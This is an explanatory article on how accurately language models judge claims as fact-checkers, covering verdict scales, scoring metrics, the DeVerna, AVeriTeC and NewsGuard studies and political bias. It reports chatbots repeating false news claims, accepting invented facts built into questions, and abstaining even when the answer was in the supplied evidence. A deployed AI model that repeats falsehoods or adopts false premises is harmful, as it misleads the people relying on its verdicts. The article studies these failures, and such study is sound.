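# How reliable language models are as fact-checkers, and how much they disagree

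## What does it mean to ask a language model whether a claim is true?

A language model is a program that produces text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing to predict which word comes next, then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok run on such models. People ask these chatbots for recipes and computer code, and they also ask whether something they have just read is true.

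Journalists use the term fact-checking for asking that last question systematically. A fact-checker picks out a public claim, compares it with evidence and publishes a judgement. The verdict is the label that sums up the judgement, such as "true", "mostly true" or "false". A language model can produce a verdict and an explanation within seconds for any claim a user types in. Whether the verdict should be believed depends on what information the model had, and measuring how often the model is right requires a standard to compare its verdicts with.

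### One claim, step by step

In March 2022 a story spread on American social media that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21% pay raise. According to Snopes' *Did Congress ‘Give Itself a 21% Raise’ in 2022?*, a right-wing magazine ran the figure in a headline on March 10, screenshots of the headline went viral on Facebook, and Donald Trump Jr. tweeted about it.

Fact-checkers in different countries handle such a story in much the same way. Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025), in *Show Me the Work*, interviewed ten of them on five continents and describe four steps, which are choosing a claim, searching for evidence, assigning a verdict and writing up the result. They have to choose first because there are always more claims than staff to check them. Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, list five questions that PolitiFact, an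 American fact-checking organisation, asks before it takes on a claim. It asks whether the claim rests on a fact that someone can verify, whether it seems misleading or sounds wrong, whether it is significant, whether others will repeat it, and whether a typical person would wonder if it is true. For the pay raise claim, the answer to all five is clearly yes.

The people Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted evidence from primary sources, such as official data and court documents, and distrusted news reports because these come with someone else's interpretation. Gigafact's *Did members of Congress receive a 21% pay raise?* (2022) cites primary sources from Congress, namely a Senate committee's summary of the spending bill and House Ethics Committee material on members' allowances. The bill did contain a 21% increase, but it was for the budgets House members use to run their offices and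 pay their staff. Members' salaries stayed at their 2009 level.

Weighing the evidence is harder than finding it, because the bill and the number are real and only the beneficiary is wrong. According to WRAL's *How we determine Truth-O-Meter ratings* (2019), a PolitiFact reporter proposes a rating and settles it with an editor, and then two more editors join the discussion. They ask whether the statement is literally true, whether it is open to another reading, whether the speaker offered evidence, and how PolitiFact has treated similar statements. The three editors then vote, and two votes decide the rating. When Warren and colleagues pressed fact-checkers on how they reach a verdict, they had trouble putting it into words, and one spoke of instinct. Another said his team guards against bias by requiring everyone to agree before publication.

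PolitiFact rated the claim about the pay raise "False". The last step of the fact-check was an article giving the reasons, *Claim is false that members of Congress got a pay raise* (Curet, 2022).

Researchers who automate fact-checking have kept roughly this order. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) divides it into detecting claims, retrieving evidence, predicting a verdict and producing a justification. CheckThat!, a recurring research competition, also includes a search for earlier fact-checks, since false claims keep reappearing in new wording. For 2026, its organisers added a task in which systems write a full article. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier evaluations, language models' articles were much worse than experts', above all in arguing from the evidence to the verdict.

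Someone who pastes a claim into a chatbot has already chosen what to check and leaves all the remaining steps of the fact-check to the model at once. The reply looks like the conclusion of a fact-check, but the model may or may not have searched for evidence, and the wording alone is a poor guide to whether it did.

### From memory, with web search, with curated evidence

A model can judge the pay-raise claim from memory, using only its training. It has no archive of articles to search, so its answer comes from the billions of numerical settings that training adjusted. If the training text contained plenty of articles debunking the pay raise, the verdict will probably be right. If the text ended before March 2022, the model has no information about the bill and can only produce what usually follows claims of that kind. Every model has such a cutoff date, which was December 2023 for the Llama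 3 models that Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues (2025) tested in *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims*.

With web search, software sends queries to a search engine and adds text from the results to the model's input before the model answers. This gives the model access to information about recent events, but it also adds sources of error. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* mentions that errors can come from the wording of the queries, the choice of sources and the way the model combines the results.

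Experiments that test verdicts "with web search" can measure rather different skills, depending on whether the search can reach a published fact-check. A model that finds Curet's article only has to repeat its verdict, while a model that does not must work out from other pages what a House office budget is. To test the harder task, Sahitaj and colleagues excluded well-known American fact-checking sites from the search, along with any result containing words like "debunk", which left 667 of their 17,856 claims without evidence. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) left the search tools on their default settings, so their models could find PolitiFact's own articles.

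Curated evidence means passages that people have chosen or written, which the model receives with the claim. DeVerna and colleagues built a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles, each ending with PolitiFact's verdict. For each claim, software gave the model the three, six or nine summaries closest to it in meaning. A model that received the right summary therefore had the answer, so a high score shows that it can recognise the relevant fact-check among several and apply it. This skill is useful because old claims often return, but a high score is weak evidence of how well the model would judge claims that nobody has checked yet.

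The request is fairly standard in experiments. Sahitaj and colleagues told their models to analyse the claim step by step, pick a verdict from a fixed list and give a short explanation. DeVerna and colleagues added "Not Enough Information" to the list so that a model could abstain (give no verdict). An ordinary chatbot user supplies no list and gets a paragraph back, so researchers who study such answers have to turn them into labels themselves.

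### Where people meet these verdicts

The most obvious place to ask a language model whether a claim is true is a chatbot. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people use one for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. The survey, carried out with the polling firm YouGov, covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Weekly use was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Of those who use chatbots for news, 33%, or about 3% of everyone surveyed, said they ask them to assess whether a news source is reliable. Assessing a source is not quite the same as checking a particular claim, so this gives only a rough idea of how common AI fact-checking is.

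Chatbot users are more likely than other people to trust the news that chatbots give them (44% against 17%). Many also seem to accept the answer without checking it. In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked, 9% of people used chatbots for news but only 4% said they always or often click through to the original source. Self-reports are not very dependable, but people would probably overstate how often they click through.

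Google also shows AI summaries, called AI Overviews, above its ordinary search results. The Reuters Institute found that in the UK, Google withholds them for queries about the latest news but shows them for background questions on the same story. On the social platform X, users can ask the chatbot Grok whether a post is true by replying to it.

Professional fact-checkers use AI mostly for the early steps of their work. Six of the ten whom Warren and colleagues interviewed in mid-2024 had tools that scan social media for claims worth checking. One used ChatGPT to pull evidence out of long documents. The fact-checkers were warier of asking AI for facts. A Ukrainian journalist who tested ChatGPT on her country's public figures got wrong answers. Several also wanted to know what the confidence scores that some tools display were based on. Such scores help only if they are calibrated, meaning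 that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

### Verdict scales and reference verdicts

To score a model, researchers compare its verdict on each claim with a reference verdict, usually one published by a professional fact-checker. They often use PolitiFact because its archive is large and its labels are consistent. DeVerna and colleagues collected more than 24,000 usable PolitiFact claims dating from 2007 to 2024.

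A verdict scale is the set of labels a fact-checker or model may choose from. PolitiFact's scale, the Truth-O-Meter, has six labels. "True" means the statement is accurate with nothing significant missing, and "Mostly True" means it is accurate but needs clarification. "Half True" means it is partly accurate but leaves out important details or context. "Mostly False" means it contains an element of truth but ignores critical facts. "False" means it is not accurate, and "Pants on Fire" means it is both inaccurate and ridiculous.

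Other organisations report their verdicts differently, as the pay raise claim shows. Snopes agreed with PolitiFact on every relevant fact but rated the claim "Mostly False". The News Literacy Project's *No, Congress didn’t vote to give itself a 21% pay raise* carries the label "misleading". Gigafact, which answers only yes or no, answered no. FactCheck.org's *Spending Bill Includes Pay Raise for Staffers, Not Members of Congress* explains the error in a summary without a rating. The British organisation Full Fact doesn't use ratings and publishes a verdict of a sentence or more. A model that answered "mostly false" would be right if scored against Snopes's rating but wrong if scored against PolitiFact's, although one could defend either label under PolitiFact's own definitions.

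Researchers often merge labels to simplify the task. Sahitaj and colleagues counted "Pants on Fire" as "False", which left five labels, and merged these into three labels and then two. Their two-label scale counts "Half True" as true, while Markowitz and colleagues grouped it with the false and misleading statements. This difference alone makes scores from different studies hard to compare. The number of labels also matters, because a random guess is right half the time with two labels and one time in six on the full Truth-O-Meter.

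How far do professionals agree with one another? Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *“Fact-checking” fact checkers*, matched 749 Snopes fact-checks from 2016 to 2022 with PolitiFact checks of the same or nearly the same claim. In 521 pairs, or 69.6%, the ratings were identical. They then went through the other 228 by hand:

| Why the ratings differed | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Snopes has finer labels, such as "satire" or "miscaptioned" | 98 |
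| The two focused on different aspects of the claim | 59 |
| The claims differed in a key detail | 57 |
| One checked earlier, when less evidence was available | 13 |
| Real contradiction | 1 |

The ratings match in about 75% of pairs, excluding the 57 that were not really the same claim. The single contradiction was over what Ben Carson meant by "anyone" in a column about voter fraud.

Other comparisons had similar results. Markowitz and colleagues examined statements by Donald Trump that both PolitiFact and the *Washington Post* had rated. The two agreed almost completely on whether a statement was false, but their ratings of how false it was had a correlation of only 0.45 (1 would be perfect). Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, had earlier found that PolitiFact and the *Post* agreed well on outright falsehoods and obvious truths but much less in the range of "Half True"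 and "Mostly False". Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, had three professionals research 207 news articles and asked 1,128 ordinary Americans to rate the same articles from the headline and opening lines. The average rating of a small, politically balanced group of laypeople correlated with the professionals' average about as well as the professionals' ratings correlated with each other. To measure agreement among several raters, researchers often report Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

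A reference verdict is therefore a strong but fallible benchmark. If a model labels a claim true and PolitiFact rates it false, the model is very probably wrong. But if their verdicts are one step apart on a six-label scale, two careful newsrooms might differ by as much.

### Accuracy, macro F1 and debunk rate

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of claims on which the model's verdict matches the reference verdict. A model can score well on fact-checkers' claims without telling true from false, because fact-checkers mostly check claims that look dubious. In the period Lee and colleagues studied, PolitiFact rated only 10.95% of its claims true or mostly true, and Snopes 28.65%.

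Suppose a test has 100 claims, 80 false and 20 true, and a model calls every one of them false. Its accuracy is 80%. Macro F1 exposes the trick. For each label one works out two shares. Precision is the share of the model's uses of the label that were correct, and recall is the share of the claims deserving the label that received it. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

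For "false", precision is 0.80 and recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.89. For "true", the model identified none of the 20 true claims, so F1 is 0. Macro F1 is the average of the two, about 0.44. A different model that gets 64 of the false claims and 16 of the true ones right also has an accuracy of 80%, but its macro F1 is 0.74.

Macro F1 suits collections like PolitiFact's, where some labels are much rarer than others, because it gives every label equal weight. But on scales with more labels, it ignores how far a wrong rating is from the correct one, so it treats rating a "True" claim "Mostly True" as just as wrong as rating it "Pants on Fire".

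Some tests contain only false claims, often well-known ones, and report a debunk rate, the share of answers that correctly reject the claim. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a chatbot repeats familiar falsehoods. But a model that calls every claim false would have a debunk rate of 100%, the same as a perfect fact-checker, however many false claims the test contained. Adding true claims would distinguish the two, because the perfect fact-checker would accept all of them and the model would accept none.

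## How often do models judge political claims correctly?

DeVerna and colleagues compared language models' labels for political claims with PolitiFact's. Models from early 2025 chose the same label as PolitiFact for fewer than half of the claims when they answered from memory. The best model with web search matched PolitiFact on 77% of the claims, and most models matched it on 80 to 90% when given summaries of PolitiFact's own articles. The researchers posted the study in November 2025 and published it in July 2026 in the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference.

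### Fifteen models and 6,137 claims

The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. Nine were standard models, four were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and two were versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini with built-in web search. Two of the Google models could also run with web search. The claims made up about a quarter of PolitiFact's archive and spanned all 18 years. Each model received the claim and the name of whoever made it, and either chose one of the six Truth-O-Meter labels or abstained.

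These are the macro F1 scores that DeVerna and colleagues report for eight of the models:

| Model | From memory | With web search | With six curated summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 (reasoning) | 0.38 | – | 0.91 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.31 | – | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
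| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | – | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | – | 0.38 |

The scores from memory are very low. Random guessing would get about 0.16 on this mix of labels, so the smallest Llama model did no better than chance. A program that answered "False" every time would have matched PolitiFact on 31% of the claims, while GPT-4o matched it on 27%. This comparison slightly understates how well GPT-4o did, because it counts abstentions as misses.

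Reasoning raised scores by 0.06 on average. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.12 higher than GPT-4o, but Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 0.03 lower than the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash. This is roughly what we would expect if the models lacked the facts, because a model with no information about what was in a spending bill can't get it by thinking for longer.

Curated summaries raised macro F1 by an average of 233% across 35 combinations of model and number of summaries. Percentage gains look large when the starting score is low. GPT-4o rose from 0.26 to 0.90, a gain of 241%, while GPT-4o with search gained only 21%, from 0.76 to 0.92, the best result in the study. Llama 3.2 3B improved by 173% but was still wrong on most claims, so very small models struggle even when the answer is in the text.

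Most of the larger models' remaining failures with the summaries were abstentions. DeepSeek-V3 was right about 97% of the time when it gave a label, but it matched PolitiFact on only 85% of all claims. The software had supplied the matching summary for 98% of claims, so the model had the answer in most of the cases where it abstained. When the matching summary was missing, models often gave a verdict anyway.

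### Why web search helped less than it could have

The search version of OpenAI's GPT-4o linked to the exact PolitiFact article containing the answer in 46% of its responses, and GPT-4o mini's search version did so in 44%. More than a third of their responses contained no link.

Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a link in only 14 of its 6,137 answers, and Flash Thinking gave none. Both scored slightly worse with search on than with it off. With scores this low, DeVerna and colleagues also think search was probably contributing very little, although a model can use a page without citing it.

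The "moderate gains" from web search are therefore an average of very different results. GPT-4o's score nearly tripled, while the Google models' scores fell slightly. These results come from particular products on their default settings in early 2025, so they are a poor guide to what a good search tool can do for a model today.

Accuracy also depends on which sources the models are given. *Contradiction to Consensus* (Biswas and Uzuner, 2026) tested five models that anyone can download, including Llama 3.1 405B and Phi-4, on LIAR, an older collection of political claims. The models chose the right label for 38% to 42% of claims with text from Google results, and for 21% to 26% with text from Wikipedia. Combining Google with Wikipedia and abstracts of medical papers lowered accuracy to around 30%; extra evidence can lower accuracy if most of it is irrelevant.

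### How serious are the errors?

Some of the errors in DeVerna and colleagues' study were probably minor. GPT-4o with both search and summaries correctly labelled at least 93% of the claims in every category except "Pants on Fire", the label for ridiculous falsehoods, where it correctly labelled 64%. When it labelled a claim "False", it was right only 85% of the time, which is consistent with it having labelled most of the missed "Pants on Fire" claims "False".

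Llama 3.2 3B, relying only on its training, made much worse mistakes. It labelled about 70% of all claims "Mostly False" and correctly identified almost none of the true ones.

A model's accuracy can depend heavily on how many labels it chooses from. In a 2023 test by Emma Hoes and others, cited by DeVerna and colleagues, GPT-3 correctly judged nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims when it had two labels. With six, its accuracy ranged from 10% on "True" claims to 47% on "Mostly True" ones.

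The task is still hard with only two labels. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) includes a test of a March 2026 version of GPT-5.4 on 2,159 PolitiFact claims. The model scored how misleading each claim was, and the researchers counted every claim above a cutoff as false. GPT-5.4 caught 91% of the false and mostly false claims but accepted only 66% of the true and mostly true ones. Its macro F1 was 0.725.

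Only 201 of those claims were true or mostly true, so the published rates imply that GPT-5.4 was right about 42% of the time when it rated a claim true. Its overall accuracy works out to 88%, slightly below the 91% you would get by calling every claim false. The researchers also used the same claims to set the cutoff, which tends to inflate a model's scores. On this evidence, GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, was good at flagging claims PolitiFact rated false but rather unreliable when rating claims true.

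### Judging evidence without the verdict attached

DeVerna and colleagues gave models summaries that revealed the verdict, so their experiment can't quite support their conclusion that models are limited by access to information rather than by how they reason over it. Testing whether models can weigh evidence requires giving them the evidence without the verdict.

AVeriTeC contains 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, according to *ClaimCheck* (2025). Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025) describe how annotators prepare each claim in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*. One person writes questions that would help settle the claim, answers them from the fact-checking article and other web pages, and picks a verdict. Another person sees only the claim, questions and answers, and also picks a verdict. The claim is included if the two verdicts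 match, either in the first round or in a second round with new annotators.

The verdict scale has four labels: "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". An example of the last is a claim from November 2020, attributed to the politician Morgan Griffith, that the USA had reduced greenhouse emissions in previous years. According to the evidence, emissions fell from 7,371 million tonnes in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, then rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018, so whether the claim holds depends on which years are compared.

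Evidence helps here as well. *ClaimCheck* lists GPT-4o at 53.2% accuracy without evidence, lower than the 61% it would get on that part of the collection by answering "refuted" every time. InFact, a system that uses GPT-4o to search a store of web pages and answer questions about the claim, reached 72.4%. A system built on Llama 3.1 70B reached 75.2%.

Even so, checking a claim in AVeriTeC is easier than investigating one from scratch. Its annotators worked from a finished fact-check, so they already had a good idea of which questions mattered.

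### The AVeriTeC competitions

AVeriTeC is also used for a shared task, a competition in which teams run their systems on the same unseen claims. The systems must find evidence themselves, usually in a collection of saved web pages that the organisers provide. A correct verdict earns a point only if the evidence is good enough.

*The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the first competition, in which the best of 21 entries scored 63%. The 2025 winner, which used a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, scored 33%. The two scores are not directly comparable because the organisers changed the competition. For 2025, they allowed only downloadable models that could run on a single graphics card in about a minute per claim. They also collected 1,000 newer claims and replaced the method of scoring evidence.

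The 33% also understates how often the verdicts were right. Under the 2025 rules, a system's evidence had to cover more than half of the facts in the annotators' evidence. A system could therefore score nothing for a correct verdict based on different evidence, although the organisers acknowledge that several sets of pages can settle the same claim.

All seven entries did badly on claims without a clear answer. The winning entry scored 0.10 on claims without enough evidence and 0.06 on claims with conflicting evidence, and four entries scored zero on both. Numerical claims were also hard, with an average score of 0.16, compared with 0.30 for claims about events.

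The competition gives teams little reason to work on the unclear cases. In the 2025 test set, 72% of claims were refuted, 4% lacked evidence and 2% had conflicting evidence. A system that leans towards "refuted" gains more than it loses, and some teams left out the rare labels. When people reviewed a small sample of the evidence, they found 17 cases of conflicting evidence, 11 of which the systems had labelled "refuted". For 2026 the organisers turned to claims that combine an image with text (*The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*, 2026).

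### Newer models on AVeriTeC

Later models still have trouble with unclear cases, even when they don't have to search. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave four models the annotators' questions and answers for 285 claims, with no web search and reasoning turned off or set to a minimum. On 100 claims with a clear answer, Claude Sonnet 5 was right 87% of the time, GPT-5.6 Terra 80%, gpt-oss-120b 79% and Mistral Small 4 68%.

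On the 150 claims with conflicting evidence, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave a one-sided verdict about 30% of the time, compared with 48% for gpt-oss-120b and 21% for Mistral Small 4. All four models received a detailed description of the "conflicting" label, an instruction not to reduce such cases to a simple verdict, and three worked examples. With only a list of labels, the rate rose to between 59% and 64%. Ordinary chatbot users don't give such instructions, so the higher rates may be closer to normal use.

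Xu then asked the same models, in a fresh conversation, whether the evidence contained material on both sides. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of the 44 claims on which it had given a one-sided verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of 45. The models could often identify conflicting evidence when asked about it directly, even though their verdicts had not reflected it. Xu cautions that no one has independently confirmed the "conflicting" labels, and some of them are surely debatable.

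A model can also be too reluctant to decide. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) tested downloadable models on 300 AVeriTeC claims, giving them the right evidence mixed with passages written for other claims. A model with 9 billion parameters (numerical settings) was right on 186 claims, while a model of the same family with 27 billion was right on only 156. The larger model declined to decide far more often and was no more accurate when it did decide. When the relevant evidence was removed, the systems still reached a verdict on 7% to 14% of the claims.

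In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026), the same team measured how much accuracy falls when a model has to search a large collection for evidence. They tested a 9-billion-parameter model on 293 claims from AVeriTeC and two Wikipedia-based datasets. The system searched either a tiny store that held little besides the annotators' evidence or the full collections, which for the Wikipedia claims contained some 20 million passages. Accuracy was 17 to 29 percentage points lower with the full collections, and letting the model search repeatedly did not make up the loss.

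This supports DeVerna and colleagues' view that access to evidence matters a great deal. But better access could not have prevented some of the errors made with the small store. The system labelled 34 claims with a clear answer "not enough information", although the model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The model abstained on 15 of these 33. It reached a verdict on the other 18, but the software's checking rules overturned it. In one of the study's examples, the claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model's reasoning correctly concluded that the evidence refuted this, but the verdict it entered was "supported".

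### Do the verdicts favour one party?

There is fairly good evidence that models' opinions lean left in the United States, but it is much less clear whether their verdicts on factual claims do too.

DeVerna and colleagues gave the models each speaker's name but did not compare error rates for Republican and Democratic speakers. Such a comparison would also be easy to misread, because a gap could arise simply from one party having a larger share of false claims. In the test described above, GPT-5.4 got 9% of false claims and 34% of true claims wrong. If 80% of one party's checked claims were false and 40% of the other's, a model with those error rates would be wrong on 14% of the first party's claims and 24% of the second's, even if it weren't told who was speaking. Comparing the parties separately on true claims and on false claims would remove this effect.

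A model that agreed perfectly with PolitiFact would still be influenced by fact-checkers' choices. *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023) found that the false statements American fact-checkers examine lean further right than the true ones, and that the size of this gap depends on the speaker's party. The gap could come from uneven selection of statements or from a real difference in how often each side says false things. The model's verdicts would reproduce it in either case.

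Attempts to measure fact-checkers' political leanings are not very convincing. *FACTors* (2025) used software that guesses a text's ideology to score fact-checking articles, and found that more organisations leaned left than right. It warns that the scores' accuracy depends on the software. *Independent fact-checking organizations exhibit a departure from political neutrality* (2024) scored six American and Indian organisations and found none neutral, though PolitiFact came closest. A deeper problem with scoring articles is that a correct refutation of a Republican's claim may well read like a left-leaning text.

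Jakob, Harbecke and colleagues (2025), in *PolBiX*, avoid much of this problem by changing the wording of claims. They swap neutral terms for loaded or softened ones and check whether a model's verdict changes. If it changes while the facts stay the same, the fact-checkers' selection of claims cannot be the cause. A few of the models showed a political lean, and telling them to be objective did not correct it. This seems to be the best available method for detecting bias in verdicts, although it detects only bias that wording can trigger.

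Other studies measure political bias instead of accuracy. *IssueBench* (2025) examined the positions models take when helping people write about political issues. On the 20 issues with data on American voters, every model was closer to Democrats than to Republicans. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) compared models' responses to mirrored political prompts. It rated the tone as consistent in 38% of cases for GPT-5.5, 39% for Claude Opus 4.7, 41% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 25% for Grok 4.3. Newer models were not reliably more even-handed. GPT-5 had a higher combined score for tone and helpfulness than GPT-5.5, and Grok 4.1 Fast had a much higher one than Grok 4.3.

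These results matter to anyone who asks a chatbot for political advice or a speech, but they are weak evidence of whether it will get a budget figure right. A model can favour one party's policies and still judge factual claims accurately, as a person can.

DeVerna and colleagues found that the OpenAI models with search mostly cited left-leaning sites, even after the researchers excluded PolitiFact. They counted a site as left-leaning if Democrats shared it on Twitter more than Republicans did, which describes the site's audience and not the accuracy of its articles. According to Stanford, NewsGuard, a company that assesses news sites, rated nearly 99% of the cited sources as generally credible. A search tool that selected sites only for their high ratings could produce the same skew if those sites have more Democratic readers.

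## How well do they handle breaking news and fake images?

Most of the claims in DeVerna and colleagues' study were old by the time the models judged them, which Stanford lists as a limitation, but people often want a verdict while a story is still new. In 2026, the best chatbots with web search answered more than 90% of multiple-choice questions about the day's news correctly. They did much worse when the question contained a falsehood, and fact-checkers found that they made many mistakes about pictures and videos.

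### Why new events are hard

A model that answers from memory has no information about events after its training cutoff, so its answer may be out of date. In late May 2025, journalists asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot who the pope was, and all three named Francis, who had died in April. Copilot's answer also included the date of his death. These examples come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, which represents public broadcasters.

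Web search helps only if the right pages exist and the software finds them. Early reports of a disaster give different death tolls, and a search may return several of them at once. False claims also appear before the pages that correct them, since anyone can invent a claim in a minute but checking it may take days.

In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, social media users claimed that flight-tracking data showed a Chinese cargo plane secretly flying to Iran. The ratings company NewsGuard looked up the flight numbers and found that none of the planes had entered Iranian airspace, which the tracking site and the airline confirmed (Talbot and Olson, 2025, *AI False Claims Monitor*). By then, however, the *Telegraph* and the Australian site News.com.au had reported the story, and a chatbot that only searches the web can't check with the airline. Six days after the claim first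 appeared, NewsGuard asked 11 leading chatbots about it, and six repeated it as fact.

### Accurate answers to accurate questions

Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six models with web search on 2,100 questions about BBC stories published that day. The test ran for two weeks in February 2026 and covered six languages. A typical question was which city had hosted the second round of peace talks between Ukraine and Russia, with five answers to choose from. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6% right, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4% and GPT-5 85.0%. The older GPT-4o mini got 69.0%.

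These scores are impressive, but the multiple-choice format helped. With search turned off, models got 51% to 61% right, far more than the 20% that random guessing would give, so they could often work out which option was likely. When the researchers removed the options in a one-day test in April, the best systems' scores fell by 11% to 13%. BBC stories are also easy to find online. All the models did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. When answering in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news site.

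More than 70% of the errors came from finding the wrong page or no useful page. When a model found a correct source, it nearly always extracted the right answer.

The results were much worse when Suzgun and colleagues altered a fact in the question. Models that had scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions scored between 19% and 70%, and the most easily misled model accepted the invented fact 64% of the time. This matters for fact-checking because people who have just read a false story often build it into their questions. "Why did China send a cargo plane to Iran?" is harder for a chatbot to answer correctly than "Did China send a cargo plane to Iran?"

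### NewsGuard's audits

NewsGuard tests chatbots only on false claims. In August 2025, it tested 10 chatbots on 10 such claims. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), NewsGuard used three kinds of prompt: a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a request from someone trying to spread it. NewsGuard (2025) reported that the chatbots repeated the false claim in 35% of their answers, up from 18% a year earlier.

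Over the same year, the share of prompts the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) attributes both changes to web search. A chatbot without search could say that an event happened after its training cutoff. Once it had search, it answered, sometimes using propaganda sites or machine-written pages.

Based on the published rates, the end of refusals accounts for roughly 8 of the 17 percentage points by which the rate of repeated falsehoods rose. In August 2024, the chatbots answered 69% of the prompts and repeated the falsehood in response to 18% of all prompts, so about 26% of their answers were false. If they had answered every prompt and been wrong equally often, the overall rate would have been 26% instead of 18%. The true contribution was probably larger, because the prompts they declined were likely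 harder than average. The rest of the rise could come from worse sources or a harder set of claims.

The chatbots also debunked more claims than before. The last column of this table is the debunk rate, which for the two August audits is what remains after subtracting the other two figures:

| NewsGuard audit | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Debunked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
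| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

So users in August 2025 were more likely than a year earlier to get a correct answer, and also more likely to get a false one. NewsGuard's monthly reports counted refusals as failures, and by that measure the failure rate fell from 49% to 35%. Whether the chatbots got better depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer. For someone deciding whether to share a post, a false answer is probably much worse.

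The figures also vary a lot from month to month. NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) put the rate of false answers at 20% in July and 35% in August. The chatbots are unlikely to have changed that much in a month, but each audit uses only 10 claims, so one especially convincing falsehood can move the result by several points. Scores for individual chatbots are even less reliable because each is based on only 30 answers. Desmarais (2025), reporting for Euronews, gives the highest rates as 57% for Inflection's Pi and 47% for Perplexity.

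NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. That rate was lower than in August 2025 but about the same as in June 2025, so the audits show no clear trend since mid-2025. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that chatbots mostly debunked foreign state propaganda in a separate test by NPR and NewsGuard later in 2026.

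NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these results because it sells reliability data, including to companies that want guardrails for their AI models. It also chooses the claims and grades the answers itself. The cargo plane story is a useful check on its diagnosis, because a chatbot that read only sites with high ratings could still have got the story wrong. NewsGuard gave the *Telegraph* 75 out of 100 and News.com.au the full 100.

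The audit tested only false claims, and a third of its prompts imitated people trying to spread misinformation, so the 35% figure is not the chance that an ordinary question about the news gets a false answer.

### The EBU and BBC study

The EBU and BBC study based its questions on ones that broadcasters' audiences had asked. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025, and graded 2,709 answers. The default models were GPT-4o for ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash for Gemini. All four assistants could use web pages.

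The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, a figure that covers more than factual errors. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, and included answers that gave no source or cited a page that didn't support the statement. Only 20% of answers had significant problems with accuracy, including misquotation. Gemini had by far the worst overall result, 76%, because of its sourcing, but the four assistants had similar rates of accuracy problems, from 18% to 22%.

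Even the 20% figure does not measure how often the assistants would misjudge a claim, because the study graded whole answers about the news, and an answer can be right on the main point but wrong about a date. Some questions, such as whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator, have no verdict that a fact-checker could publish. The journalists also asked the assistants to use material from the journalists' own broadcasters where possible. Few ordinary users do that, and it may have led to more sourcing errors.

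Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The earthquake was no longer a developing story when the journalists asked, but reports from different days were still online, and assistants often mixed them together.

The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024. For the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in that test to 37% in the later one, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%. The first test used paid versions of three of the assistants, so the improvement may be slightly greater than these figures show.

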